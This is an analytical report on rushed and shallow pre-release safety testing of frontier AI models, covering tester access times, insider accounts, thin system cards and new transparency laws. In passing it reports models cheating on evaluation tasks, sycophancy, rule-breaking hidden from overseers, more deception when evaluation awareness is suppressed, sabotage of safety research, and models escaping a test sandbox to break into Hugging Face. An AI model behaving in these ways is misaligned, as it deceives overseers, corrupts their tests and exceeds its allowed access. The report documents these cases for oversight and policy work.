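Developers could give testers more time by letting them in earlier, but the testers would then be working with an unfinished model. METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 on an earlier checkpoint, and it also tested an earlier checkpoint of o3. Apollo spent its three days with Astra on a near-final version. Charnock and colleagues raise this as an objection to the 20-day standard, because a model can change so much in four weeks that the tested version no longer resembles the released one.

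Testers can build and debug their tests on an early checkpoint and then repeat the most important ones on the final version, so the objection is weaker than it looks. OpenAI already gives some testers both versions. Only the repeat tests have to happen at the end, and they may take a few days instead of four weeks. Three days with a near-final model would be much less limiting after a month with earlier versions, but Apollo had only three days in total to test Astra.

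Full testing of the final version conflicts most with a launch date. To give outside testers 20 business days with it, a company would have to hold back a finished product for four weeks while its rivals kept releasing theirs. This is the clearest reason to expect time pressure to keep testing periods short, even when nobody at the company decides to cut them.

### Longest access, and who used the model first

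The table mostly records one tester per model, and another tester may have had longer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked the companies for the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release. It also asked whether outside tests finished before or after broad internal deployment, which it defines as normal use by many teams within the company. The answers below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and the winter 2025 edition, which used the same questions.

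| Company and model | Edition | Longest access | Outside tests finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | winter 2025 | 2 to 3 weeks | after broad internal deployment |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | winter 2025 | 3 to 5 weeks | not given |
| xAI, Grok 4 | winter 2025 | over 5 weeks | before |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), GLM-4.6 | winter 2025 | not given | before, for certain risks |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | summer 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | after broad internal deployment |
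| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | summer 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | not given |
| Meta, Muse Spark | summer 2026 | not given | before |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | summer 2026 | not given | not given |

The GPT-5.5 answer shows that one tester's window can be misleading. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had eight days to test the model, while another evaluator had more than two weeks. On these figures, OpenAI's longest window did not change between the two editions, and Google DeepMind's became shorter. Neither company's longest window in 2026 reached four weeks.

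xAI reported the longest access in either edition, more than five weeks for Grok 4, but this is also the hardest figure to confirm. xAI did not name the evaluators, released the model without a system card, and did not answer the 2026 survey. All the answers come from the companies themselves, and the institute's bands are so wide that a testing period could shrink by several days without changing band.

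OpenAI's answer about internal deployment was the same both times. The Future of Life Institute now considers OpenAI the leading company on risk assessment, partly because it works with so many outside testers, but those testers finished only after many of OpenAI's own teams were using the model. This order does no harm when the risk is misuse by the public, since the public doesn't have the model yet. It matters more for a model that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company, because an employee's coding assistant already has access to the systems it would need. OpenAI acknowledged this danger in its reply and said it was monitoring its internal coding agents. It has since added the alignment test that can block internal use, but it runs that test itself. The institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use begins.

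If staff were already using GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 widely while outside tests were unfinished, OpenAI had working versions it could have shared with testers sooner, so late training can't fully explain the short testing windows.

Besides the launch date, one possible explanation for the limits on testers' time is security. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper that Google supported, counts time-bound access among the established principles for protecting a model from theft or leaks. Security is a good reason to end access on a fixed date, but it doesn't explain why UK AISI had eight days with one Claude Opus model and three working days with the next, unless Anthropic thought the second needed much tighter protection.

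Testers are also short of staff. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, citing limited capacity and an existing, longer collaboration with OpenAI. A 20-day window is of little use to an organisation that can only spare staff for five days. The shortage gets worse if several developers launch in the same month, so a race between companies can reduce outside testing even if each offers generous access.

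### Deeper access in fewer days

Testers got to see more, although their testing periods stayed short. In April 2025, METR had to judge o3 mainly by its behavior. Fourteen months later, for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint, a version that OpenAI calls "railfree", the model's raw written reasoning, and information about incidents inside the company. METR does not say in its summary how long it had this access. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning during its three days of testing, and UK AISI saw unpublished details of the GPT-5.5 safeguards it was attacking.

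Testers learn more per hour with this kind of access. A tester who can read the reasoning behind a strange answer may learn in minutes what would otherwise take dozens of repeated runs. Counting only the days of testing therefore makes 2026 look worse than it was.

Most of this is still what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, in which the tester sends questions and reads the replies. Their category includes access to raw reasoning, early checkpoints and versions without refusal training. The next level would let testers retrain the model on their own data or see some of its internal calculations, which can bring out abilities that questioning misses. In the 2026 survey, the deepest access that OpenAI and Meta reported was a version without refusal training or filters, and Google DeepMind reported only that it had switched the filters off.

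Even with deeper access, METR did not get a figure it considered robust for its main measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours) if it excluded those attempts. METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models. METR did not blame a lack of time, but a short testing period leaves no room for work like repairing the tasks Sol exploited and running them again.

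METR also doubts that a longer window before release would be enough. It wants to know whether training is making models better behaved or only better at evading detection, and it argues that this is impossible to establish without deep access to the developer's internal systems. So it has moved some of its work away from launches. METR lists six model evaluations in partnership with developers in 2025 and two in 2026, of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In 2026 it also carried out two broader risk assessments, one from February to March and the other from August to October. Launch dates can't shorten assessments that aren't tied to them, but these assessments may finish too late to stop the release of a dangerous model.

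## What insiders and the labs themselves say about rushed testing

A developer's own testers rarely publish how long they had to test a model. The public learns about their deadlines from staff who talk to reporters, usually anonymously, or from the company when it admits to a problem. Anonymous staff may exaggerate, and safety teams nearly always want more time. A company's admission is stronger evidence because the company has little to gain by telling customers it rushed.

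### One week for GPT-4o

The first detailed account concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The Washington Post published it that July, and the Sun Journal carried the full text. Three people familiar with the matter said members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to speed through the tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, although some employees complained. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. All three asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

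GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its 2023 Preparedness Framework. Employees expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that the company treated the new procedure as an afterthought.

Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, denied that the company had cut corners but admitted that the launch "was stressful for our teams". An anonymous representative of the preparedness team confirmed that the tests had taken one week. He thought that was enough time, but acknowledged that the schedule had been "squeezed" and that the team didn't want to repeat the experience. Held said OpenAI would allow more time for testing in future.

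Both sides therefore agree that testing took a week but disagree about whether that was enough. The representative described preparations that make the week look more adequate. He said that in April he had warned the leadership, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that time would be tight. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready.

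Money and planning can speed up testing more than the analysis that follows. The team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, that it would have limited time to study them. The fallback plan of having a second model ready removes the main reason to ignore a bad result, because the company can still launch on time. But the plan works only if a week of testing exposes the problem and the reviewers have time to recognise it.

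OpenAI kept the launch date for GPT-4 Omni but held back some multimedia features for more safety work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, the company delayed the voice function until the autumn for this reason.

GPT-4o may not have been an isolated case. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI that February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates on a podcast. His account is separate evidence because he left before GPT-4o came out and spoke under his own name.

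### Days for o3, and the case for automation

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The newspaper's eight sources described less thorough tests, fewer resources and less time spent on reducing risks, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) put the testing time for the coming o3 model at under a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. The word "reckless" in the title of City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* comes from a current tester. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said on the record that AI companies are "all in a rush".

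Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the change, because the six months covered a whole testing campaign and METR had two to three weeks with o3.

Two of the sources' complaints are harder to dismiss because they concern what OpenAI tested as well as how long it spent testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises both. OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse with specially trained versions of its models, which requires custom data, fine-tuning and outside experts, but the newspaper reported that it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini included a result showing that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but no such result for newer models.

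The other complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then released later versions. A former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* lists evaluations on a "near-final-checkpoint" and warns that the released model's exact scores may differ. Testing a checkpoint matters little if the later changes were small, but outsiders cannot check whether they were.

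OpenAI's main answer was that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it follows best practice and documents what it does.

Automation is a good explanation for some of the reduction in testing time. If one program asks a model thousands of questions and another marks the answers, work that once took weeks may take a day. Automation could also explain why OpenAI needed fewer people. But it doesn't explain the missing fine-tuned tests, which need custom data and outside experts, where automation saves least. OpenAI might have skipped them because it had concluded that fine-tuning would not change its risk ratings. In the published summaries, though, it defended itself by saying that nobody required the tests, without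 claiming that they had stopped being useful.

Time pressure is a better explanation for the missing tests, because OpenAI left out the slowest kind of test and the sources said it was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. It is not the whole explanation, because OpenAI was giving METR more time with its models during the same months.

### Good scores and uneasy testers

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o with a flaw that its automated tests had missed. By 27 April it was clear that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update the next day, and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

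The sycophancy came partly from training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Together with other changes, the new reward probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each model before launch, a step it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them thought the behaviour felt "slightly off", though they worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its pre-launch evaluations measured it. It weighed the good results against the staff's vague unease and launched the model, which it later said was "the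 wrong call".

OpenAI did not blame a deadline or describe skipping any scheduled check. The case is evidence about automation, which was supposed to speed up testing without making it worse. The quick tests missed a problem that experienced testers had partly noticed and that users made obvious within days. With more hands-on testing, those who felt the model was "slightly off" might have reached a definite objection. Delaying the release would have done little harm, since it was a routine update to a model that had already had several in less than a year.

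OpenAI promised to add a sycophancy test and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems it could not measure precisely, even when user trials looked good. These changes strengthen human judgement, but OpenAI made these commitments after a public embarrassment, and few dangerous abilities would cause one within days.

### The "code red" launch

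In early December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, which was losing traffic and market share as Google gained ground. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, having brought the launch forward from later that month because of competitors, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.2 release date code red Google response*. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* adds that some employees reportedly asked for a delay to improve the model further.

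OpenAI denied that the code red had set GPT-5.2's release date. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, said the extra resources had helped, but "that's not the reason it's coming out this week in particular" (Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*). Asked about the pace of releases, she told Axios that the company works on several versions of its models at a time (*OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, 2025). Executives also said that business customers such as Harvey, Notion and Box had been trying GPT-5.2 for "several weeks". Fortune's *OpenAI GPT-5.2 launch aims to silence concerns it is falling behind Google* (2025) inferred from this that OpenAI had finished the model before the code red.

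This is good evidence that a rival can lead a lab to launch sooner, but weak evidence that safety testing suffered. The employees wanted time to improve the product, and the reports do not describe any shortened safety test. If customers really had the model for several weeks, OpenAI's safety testers could have had it for as long, which is longer than most outside testers have had with a new model.

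At the same launch, OpenAI postponed its "adult mode" from December to the first quarter of 2026. It was still working on how to identify teenagers without misclassifying adults. As it had with GPT-4o's voice function, OpenAI released the main model while delaying a feature whose safeguards weren't ready.

### What Anthropic admits

The most direct admission of haste is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, under the heading "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". Because they were short of time, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix faults.

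Anthropic has warned that a model with hidden goals could tamper with tests to look safer or less capable than it is. The company also warned that if development schedules remain compressed, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

Anthropic judged the risk from Opus 4.6 to be insignificant because models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have coherent, dangerous goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. The second reason is partly circular, since some of the evidence presumably came from software that the model had helped to repair. Outside tests would be a more independent check, but UK AISI had only three working days with the model.

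Anthropic had not cut the number of tests for Opus 4.6, and it described the safety evaluation as its most comprehensive yet. But the tests no longer settled the most important questions. Anthropic could easily rule out that a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher if its scores fell below a certain level, and Opus 4.6 had roughly reached that level. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

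None of the 16 believed that Opus 4.6 could fully replace such a researcher with the tools available then or soon. But some thought it already could with powerful enough tools. In one automated test, an experimental set of tools more than doubled the model's performance, so more work on elicitation might have changed the answer.

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. The model's system card contains a second admission, quoted in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. Anthropic had asked Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it had shared with only a few customers, to review a near-final draft of the card's alignment section. Mythos Preview wrote that the assessment "was assembled under real time pressure", that the assessors had identified questions they would have liked more time to resolve, and that they had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier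 models. Anthropic wrote that it broadly agreed. All Things How gives the same account.

The main open question was how much of Opus 4.7's good behaviour depended on it recognising that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, its deceptive behaviour increased somewhat more than in earlier models. Anthropic disclosed this result but had not fully explained it when it released the model.

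Anthropic asked the reviewing model whether the draft was a fair summary of the company's internal investigations, not whether the model being assessed was safe, as thezvi points out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. That was the right request for learning about haste, though a review written by a model may seem like poor evidence. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Opus 4.8, it explained that the reviewing model could read most of the staff's internal discussion of the assessment. The complaint about time seems to have started with the people doing the work, and the company endorsed it.

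It is less clear whether a model reviewer would flag a misleading draft. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suggested testing this by making the summary unreasonable to varying degrees and seeing whether the review changed.

Anthropic publishes unusually long system cards, so these admissions don't show that it rushes more than its rivals. Admitting haste also carries fairly little risk for a lab when the same document concludes that the model is safe enough to release.

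### Depth before quantity

In these accounts, developers cut the depth of internal testing first. They still run the tests, and now run more of them, but they spend less time on fine-tuning and following up strange results, and they give reviewers less time to think.

Anthropic's reports on its experts' time suggest the same thing. The alignment assessment for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 drew on "hundreds of hours of expert time". Anthropic reported "many hundreds" for Mythos Preview in April and "over a hundred" for Opus 4.8 in May. In all three cases, it generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts, and experts read hundreds or thousands of them. These figures are vague, and Opus 4.8 may have needed less study because it was less capable than Mythos Preview. Still, the reported expert time fell while the reported number of generated transcripts stayed in the same range.

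Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, that it may omit some of the most laborious work, such as uplift trials, if a model does not push the frontier of what AI can do. Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and Anthropic's reason for omitting them is that the results are unlikely to change its assessment. The biology results for Opus 5 appear only under headings for automated evaluations, whereas those for Opus 4.6 also included uplift trials and expert red-teaming.

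Anthropic gave a reason for this change of judgement and did not mention a deadline. The change makes sense when a new model is clearly weaker than one already studied. But Opus 5 performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on the automated tests for chemical and biological risk, and slightly better on some. Anthropic had to use other evidence to conclude that Mythos 5 was still stronger. A trial with people would have been especially useful when the results were this close.

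Human judgement is cut next. Experts get less time, or labs overrule them because the numbers look good, as happened with sycophancy. Models increasingly do the checking instead. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that most of the evaluating models belong to the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

Developers sometimes add a test when they are worried, but the new test can be shallow. Anthropic had previously let staff use a new version as soon as the tests during training looked acceptable. With Mythos Preview, it first kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. The team found no reason to stop, but monitoring of later internal use revealed the worst behaviour, including rare cases in which early versions broke rules and tried to hide it.

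Anthropic concluded that the 24-hour limit had "encouraged focus on the most blatant failures". It also had difficulty imitating, in automated tests, the long working sessions it was most worried about. It found attempts at concealment in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. Even at 0.001%, testers would need about 300,000 realistic interactions for a 95% chance of seeing one attempt. Anthropic kept the new check and plans to rehearse it on earlier versions, which should leave more of the 24 hours for testing.

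The evidence on whether labs test the final version of a model is mixed. OpenAI relied partly on tests of near-final checkpoints for o3-mini. Anthropic tests the final version of its models by default. When it assessed Opus 4.6 for dangerous abilities, it took the cautious approach of using the highest score that any version had reached. Even so, the model that reviewed the Opus 4.8 card recommended that Anthropic confirm it had checked one claim on the release version.

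This mostly fits the prediction that developers cut what outsiders cannot see. Readers can count the tests in a system card and often learn which version the developer tested, but the card rarely shows how long anyone spent on a result that looked wrong.

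## Late, thin and missing safety documents

Several models released in 2025 and 2026 had no system card on launch day, although their developers had all promised to report publicly on their most capable models.

In July 2023, OpenAI, Google and other leading developers agreed at the White House to report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to include safety evaluations, with tests for dangerous capabilities where these could be responsibly disclosed (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). xAI did not join that agreement but made a similar promise in Seoul.

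| Product | Release | Its own safety document | Gap | Missing at launch | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | system card | none reported |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 17 April 2025 | 23 days | model card | "experimental" release, report "forthcoming" |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | none | – | system card | "not a frontier model" |
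| OpenAI o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | none | – | separate results for Pro | same underlying model as o3 |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | model card | none given |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | none | – | separate results for Pro | none stated, but same underlying model |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | none | – | separate results for Pro | none stated, but same underlying model |

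OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, about two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed its American rivals with its R1 model. At first only OpenAI's highest-paying subscribers could use the agent, and OpenAI published the system card on the day other paying users got access. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental while advertising it as its most capable model. Both companies acted as if the duty to report began with a later, fuller release, although the public could already have misused either product.

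OpenAI's reason for not publishing a safety report on GPT-4.1, that it was not a frontier model, is easier to defend. The White House promise covered only models above the state of the art, and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI aimed at programmers, was not its strongest model. The weakness is that the developer decides which of its models count as frontier models.

xAI did not answer questions about Grok 4's card, as Nolan reported, and users found some of the model's faults themselves. Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a meme about an earlier version that had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then changed the model's instructions.

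Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, argued that companies that break even these promises must be releasing models too quickly. Haste explains the late cards from OpenAI and Google fairly well, because a card published three weeks after launch suggests that the company launched when the product was ready and finished the paperwork later. It explains GPT-4.1 less well, since OpenAI said from the start that it would not publish a card. xAI published Grok 4's card only after weeks of criticism, so it may have been rushed or may have initially chosen not to publish one.

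### The hard case of GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day in March 2026, but the introduction to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names only Thinking. Two safety researchers then complained in a public post that OpenAI had published no safety tests of Pro, which they said was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous kinds of work.

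They had noticed the problem by accident. While working on a different evaluation, they ran a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a mistake that cost $6,000. Without tools, Pro scored 78.3% on questions about scientific figures, about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did with tools. They looked for official results to compare with theirs and found none.

Pro is the same model with more computing power for each question. OpenAI says the GPT-5 version uses "parallel test time compute", which means it works on several attempts at once. OpenAI doesn't publish the details, but such systems usually choose or combine the best attempts.

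Suppose a single attempt at a dangerous task succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%. The user benefits only if the system can recognise the successful attempt. If it does this half the time, the user gets a working answer in 32% of cases, still more than six times the rate for a single attempt.

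A successful attempt is easiest to recognize in hacking, where a program can test whether an attack works. A laboratory protocol is harder to check without a laboratory, so the extra computing may add less in biology. The actual gain is also smaller than the formula predicts, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

OpenAI treats tests of the Thinking version as a proxy for Pro partly because both versions have the same weights and safety training. A second argument is that anyone with access to the Thinking version can send it a question twenty times and ask another model to pick the best reply. The Thinking version is therefore safe to release only if it is safe when people use it that way, and a thorough test of it would already cover most of what Pro can do.

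This argument is sound if the tests give the base model many attempts and good tools. Tests that allow only one attempt per question will understate what Pro can do. Outsiders also can't imitate Pro perfectly, because OpenAI hides the model's full reasoning from users, while its own system can presumably compare the reasoning behind each attempt.

OpenAI has sometimes tested the Pro version directly instead of relying on the proxy. In August 2025, it ran its biology evaluations on both GPT-5 and its Pro version because the base model was close to the "High" risk threshold and extra computing could raise its scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro came out, calls the base results "strong proxies" but says OpenAI tested Pro separately where the Pro setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

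The lack of separate results for GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro was therefore a cut compared with GPT-5. The cut may have been justified, though OpenAI could have briefly explained why. GPT-5.4 Thinking already had safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity, so a better score from Pro would have changed little unless it came near the next level, Critical.

The researchers corrected their post after readers pointed out that Pro versions had lacked their own system cards since at least o3-pro, that other people had already complained, and that Pro was probably the Thinking model with additional systems built around it. They withdrew their claim that nobody had commented before and apologised for not searching harder. They still recommended that a small independent team test such systems soon after release. Even before the correction, they had thought GPT-5.4 Pro was highly unlikely to pose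 a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's other safeguards.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had made a similar criticism of o3-pro. He argued that a system card should cover the whole system, not only the model inside it. He wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because other launches were a better use of its time, it should have admitted that. In *GPT 5.5*, though, Zvi considers the newer policy of testing Pro only where it matters to be fine in most cases.

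After the correction, the complaint is mainly that OpenAI gave no figure, for two releases in a row, for how much the extra computing adds. Outsiders need that figure to estimate how dangerous AI has become.

### Thin documents that arrive on time

When Google finally published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, AI governance expert Kevin Bankston called it "meager" and "worrisome". Meta's card for Llama 4, from the same month, was about as short and drew similar criticism. Google said it would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family", according to Fortune. Bankston worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave quite differently from the original model.

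Google's later documents partly support him. In November 2025, Google published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes a first look at misalignment. Three months later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with only a model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which calls the model Google's most advanced for complex tasks.

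The card also omitted what Google called "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it made after testing. Google disclosed them in a comment on a Future of Life Institute survey, which asked companies whether they had released the same version of their latest flagship model that went through the final safety evaluations. Google chose the answer that it had modified the model and described every change in its documentation, but the option for undescribed changes fits better. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai answered that they had released the version they tested. OpenAI's answer is unclear because the institute printed Google's comment in OpenAI's column too, apparently by mistake.

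Google argued that its full framework reports do describe such changes, and that Gemini 3 Pro was its last "new" flagship under its safety framework. But elsewhere in the survey, it linked to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card as the account of tests on "our last release of a new model". The changes may well have been trivial, but someone reading the card in February could not have known about them until the institute published its survey in July.

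Cards can also get thinner by referring to older ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card, from July 2026, refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for more on the model's limitations and acceptable uses. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash* card, from May, refers them to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the same subjects and for the approach to evaluation. This saves work when nothing has changed, especially for a company that releases a model every few weeks, but readers have to assume that an assessment of a model two generations older still applies.

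Borrowing results from another model is safer when that model is stronger. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* relies on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro for a live translation model that Google had found to be less capable. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not reach the framework's danger levels when tested with Deep Think, Google's setting for extra computing, so a weaker model is unlikely to reach them. OpenAI's proxy for Pro needs more justification because it uses results from a weaker setting to judge a stronger one.

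Even a very long system card can be thin in places. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula, compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal software, very large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic doesn't sell.

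Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic put too reassuring a headline on the Mythos 5 card, which disclosed three declines in safety. UK AISI had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model was also worse at resisting prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, and at handling risks of self-harm. OpenAI reported comparable declines in its GPT-5.5 documentation.

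Anthropic had also stopped disclosing some of the details its earlier cards included about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training and so scores too high. Simula judged that Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did.

### Lower transparency scores, longer cards

The broadest measure of openness, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The mean score in the December report was 41, down 17 points from the year before but 4 points above 2023. OpenAI's score fell 14 points, Meta's 29 and Mistral's 37.

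Changes to the index explain part of the fall. The researchers revised the indicators for the first time and made several stricter, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less. They also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the mean would have been about 50, or 8 points below the 2024 figure instead of 17. The index also covers many subjects besides safety, such as training data and model size.

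Companies' participation also dropped. The share of companies contacted by Stanford CRFM that agreed to submit transparency reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, a measure that tougher scoring doesn't directly affect. Anthropic and Mistral, which had prepared reports in 2024, left the researchers to collect the information themselves in 2025.

Over the same period, some system cards grew much longer. Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.7, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are each more than 200 pages long. A company can publish hundreds of pages of test results and still not disclose its training data. Longer cards also don't necessarily make models easier to compare. In one week around the start of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, found that most models came with some documentation, but that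 the companies often ran different tests, or the same test with different tools and settings.

Chinese developers publish far less safety documentation. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The China Economic Review (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* that the researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models. Nine of those had a result at or before launch, and the other 22 had one only afterwards. The count begins before system cards were standard anywhere, and the companies may have tested their models privately.

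### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made part of this voluntary practice a legal duty. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, give the results and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. The law firm ZwillGen says an ordinary system card can satisfy these requirements.

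Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. They must publish material changes within 30 days, and the law forbids misleading statements about compliance. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to notify the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

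The law probably does not require safety documents for Pro versions, because it applies to new or substantially modified models. A Pro version that runs the same weights with more computing power may be neither.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and a law in Illinois follow the same approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

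The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can leave regulators with much more information about a model than the public has. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a full report on each of their most capable models by the time they release it. The office can allow up to 15 more business days if the developer acts in good faith and supplies an interim report. Signatories have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Code is voluntary, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act, the law behind it.

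### Alleged breaches

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect and concerned a model that had a system card. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The coding model was the first that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The framework required safeguards against deception, sabotage and hidden abilities for such models, and the Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

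OpenAI denied any violation, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and argued that a model needed the extra safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods. Its tests and experts suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, though the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, thought the wording was perfectly clear.

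OpenAI explained its reading of the framework in the system card, on the day it released the model. If the wording really was unclear, the law would have allowed OpenAI to correct it beforehand. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, noted that SB 53 mostly requires companies to choose their own plan, follow it and be honest about it. The attorney general's office would not comment on whether it was investigating.

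California did act against OpenAI later that year, but over a different matter and mainly under older laws. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

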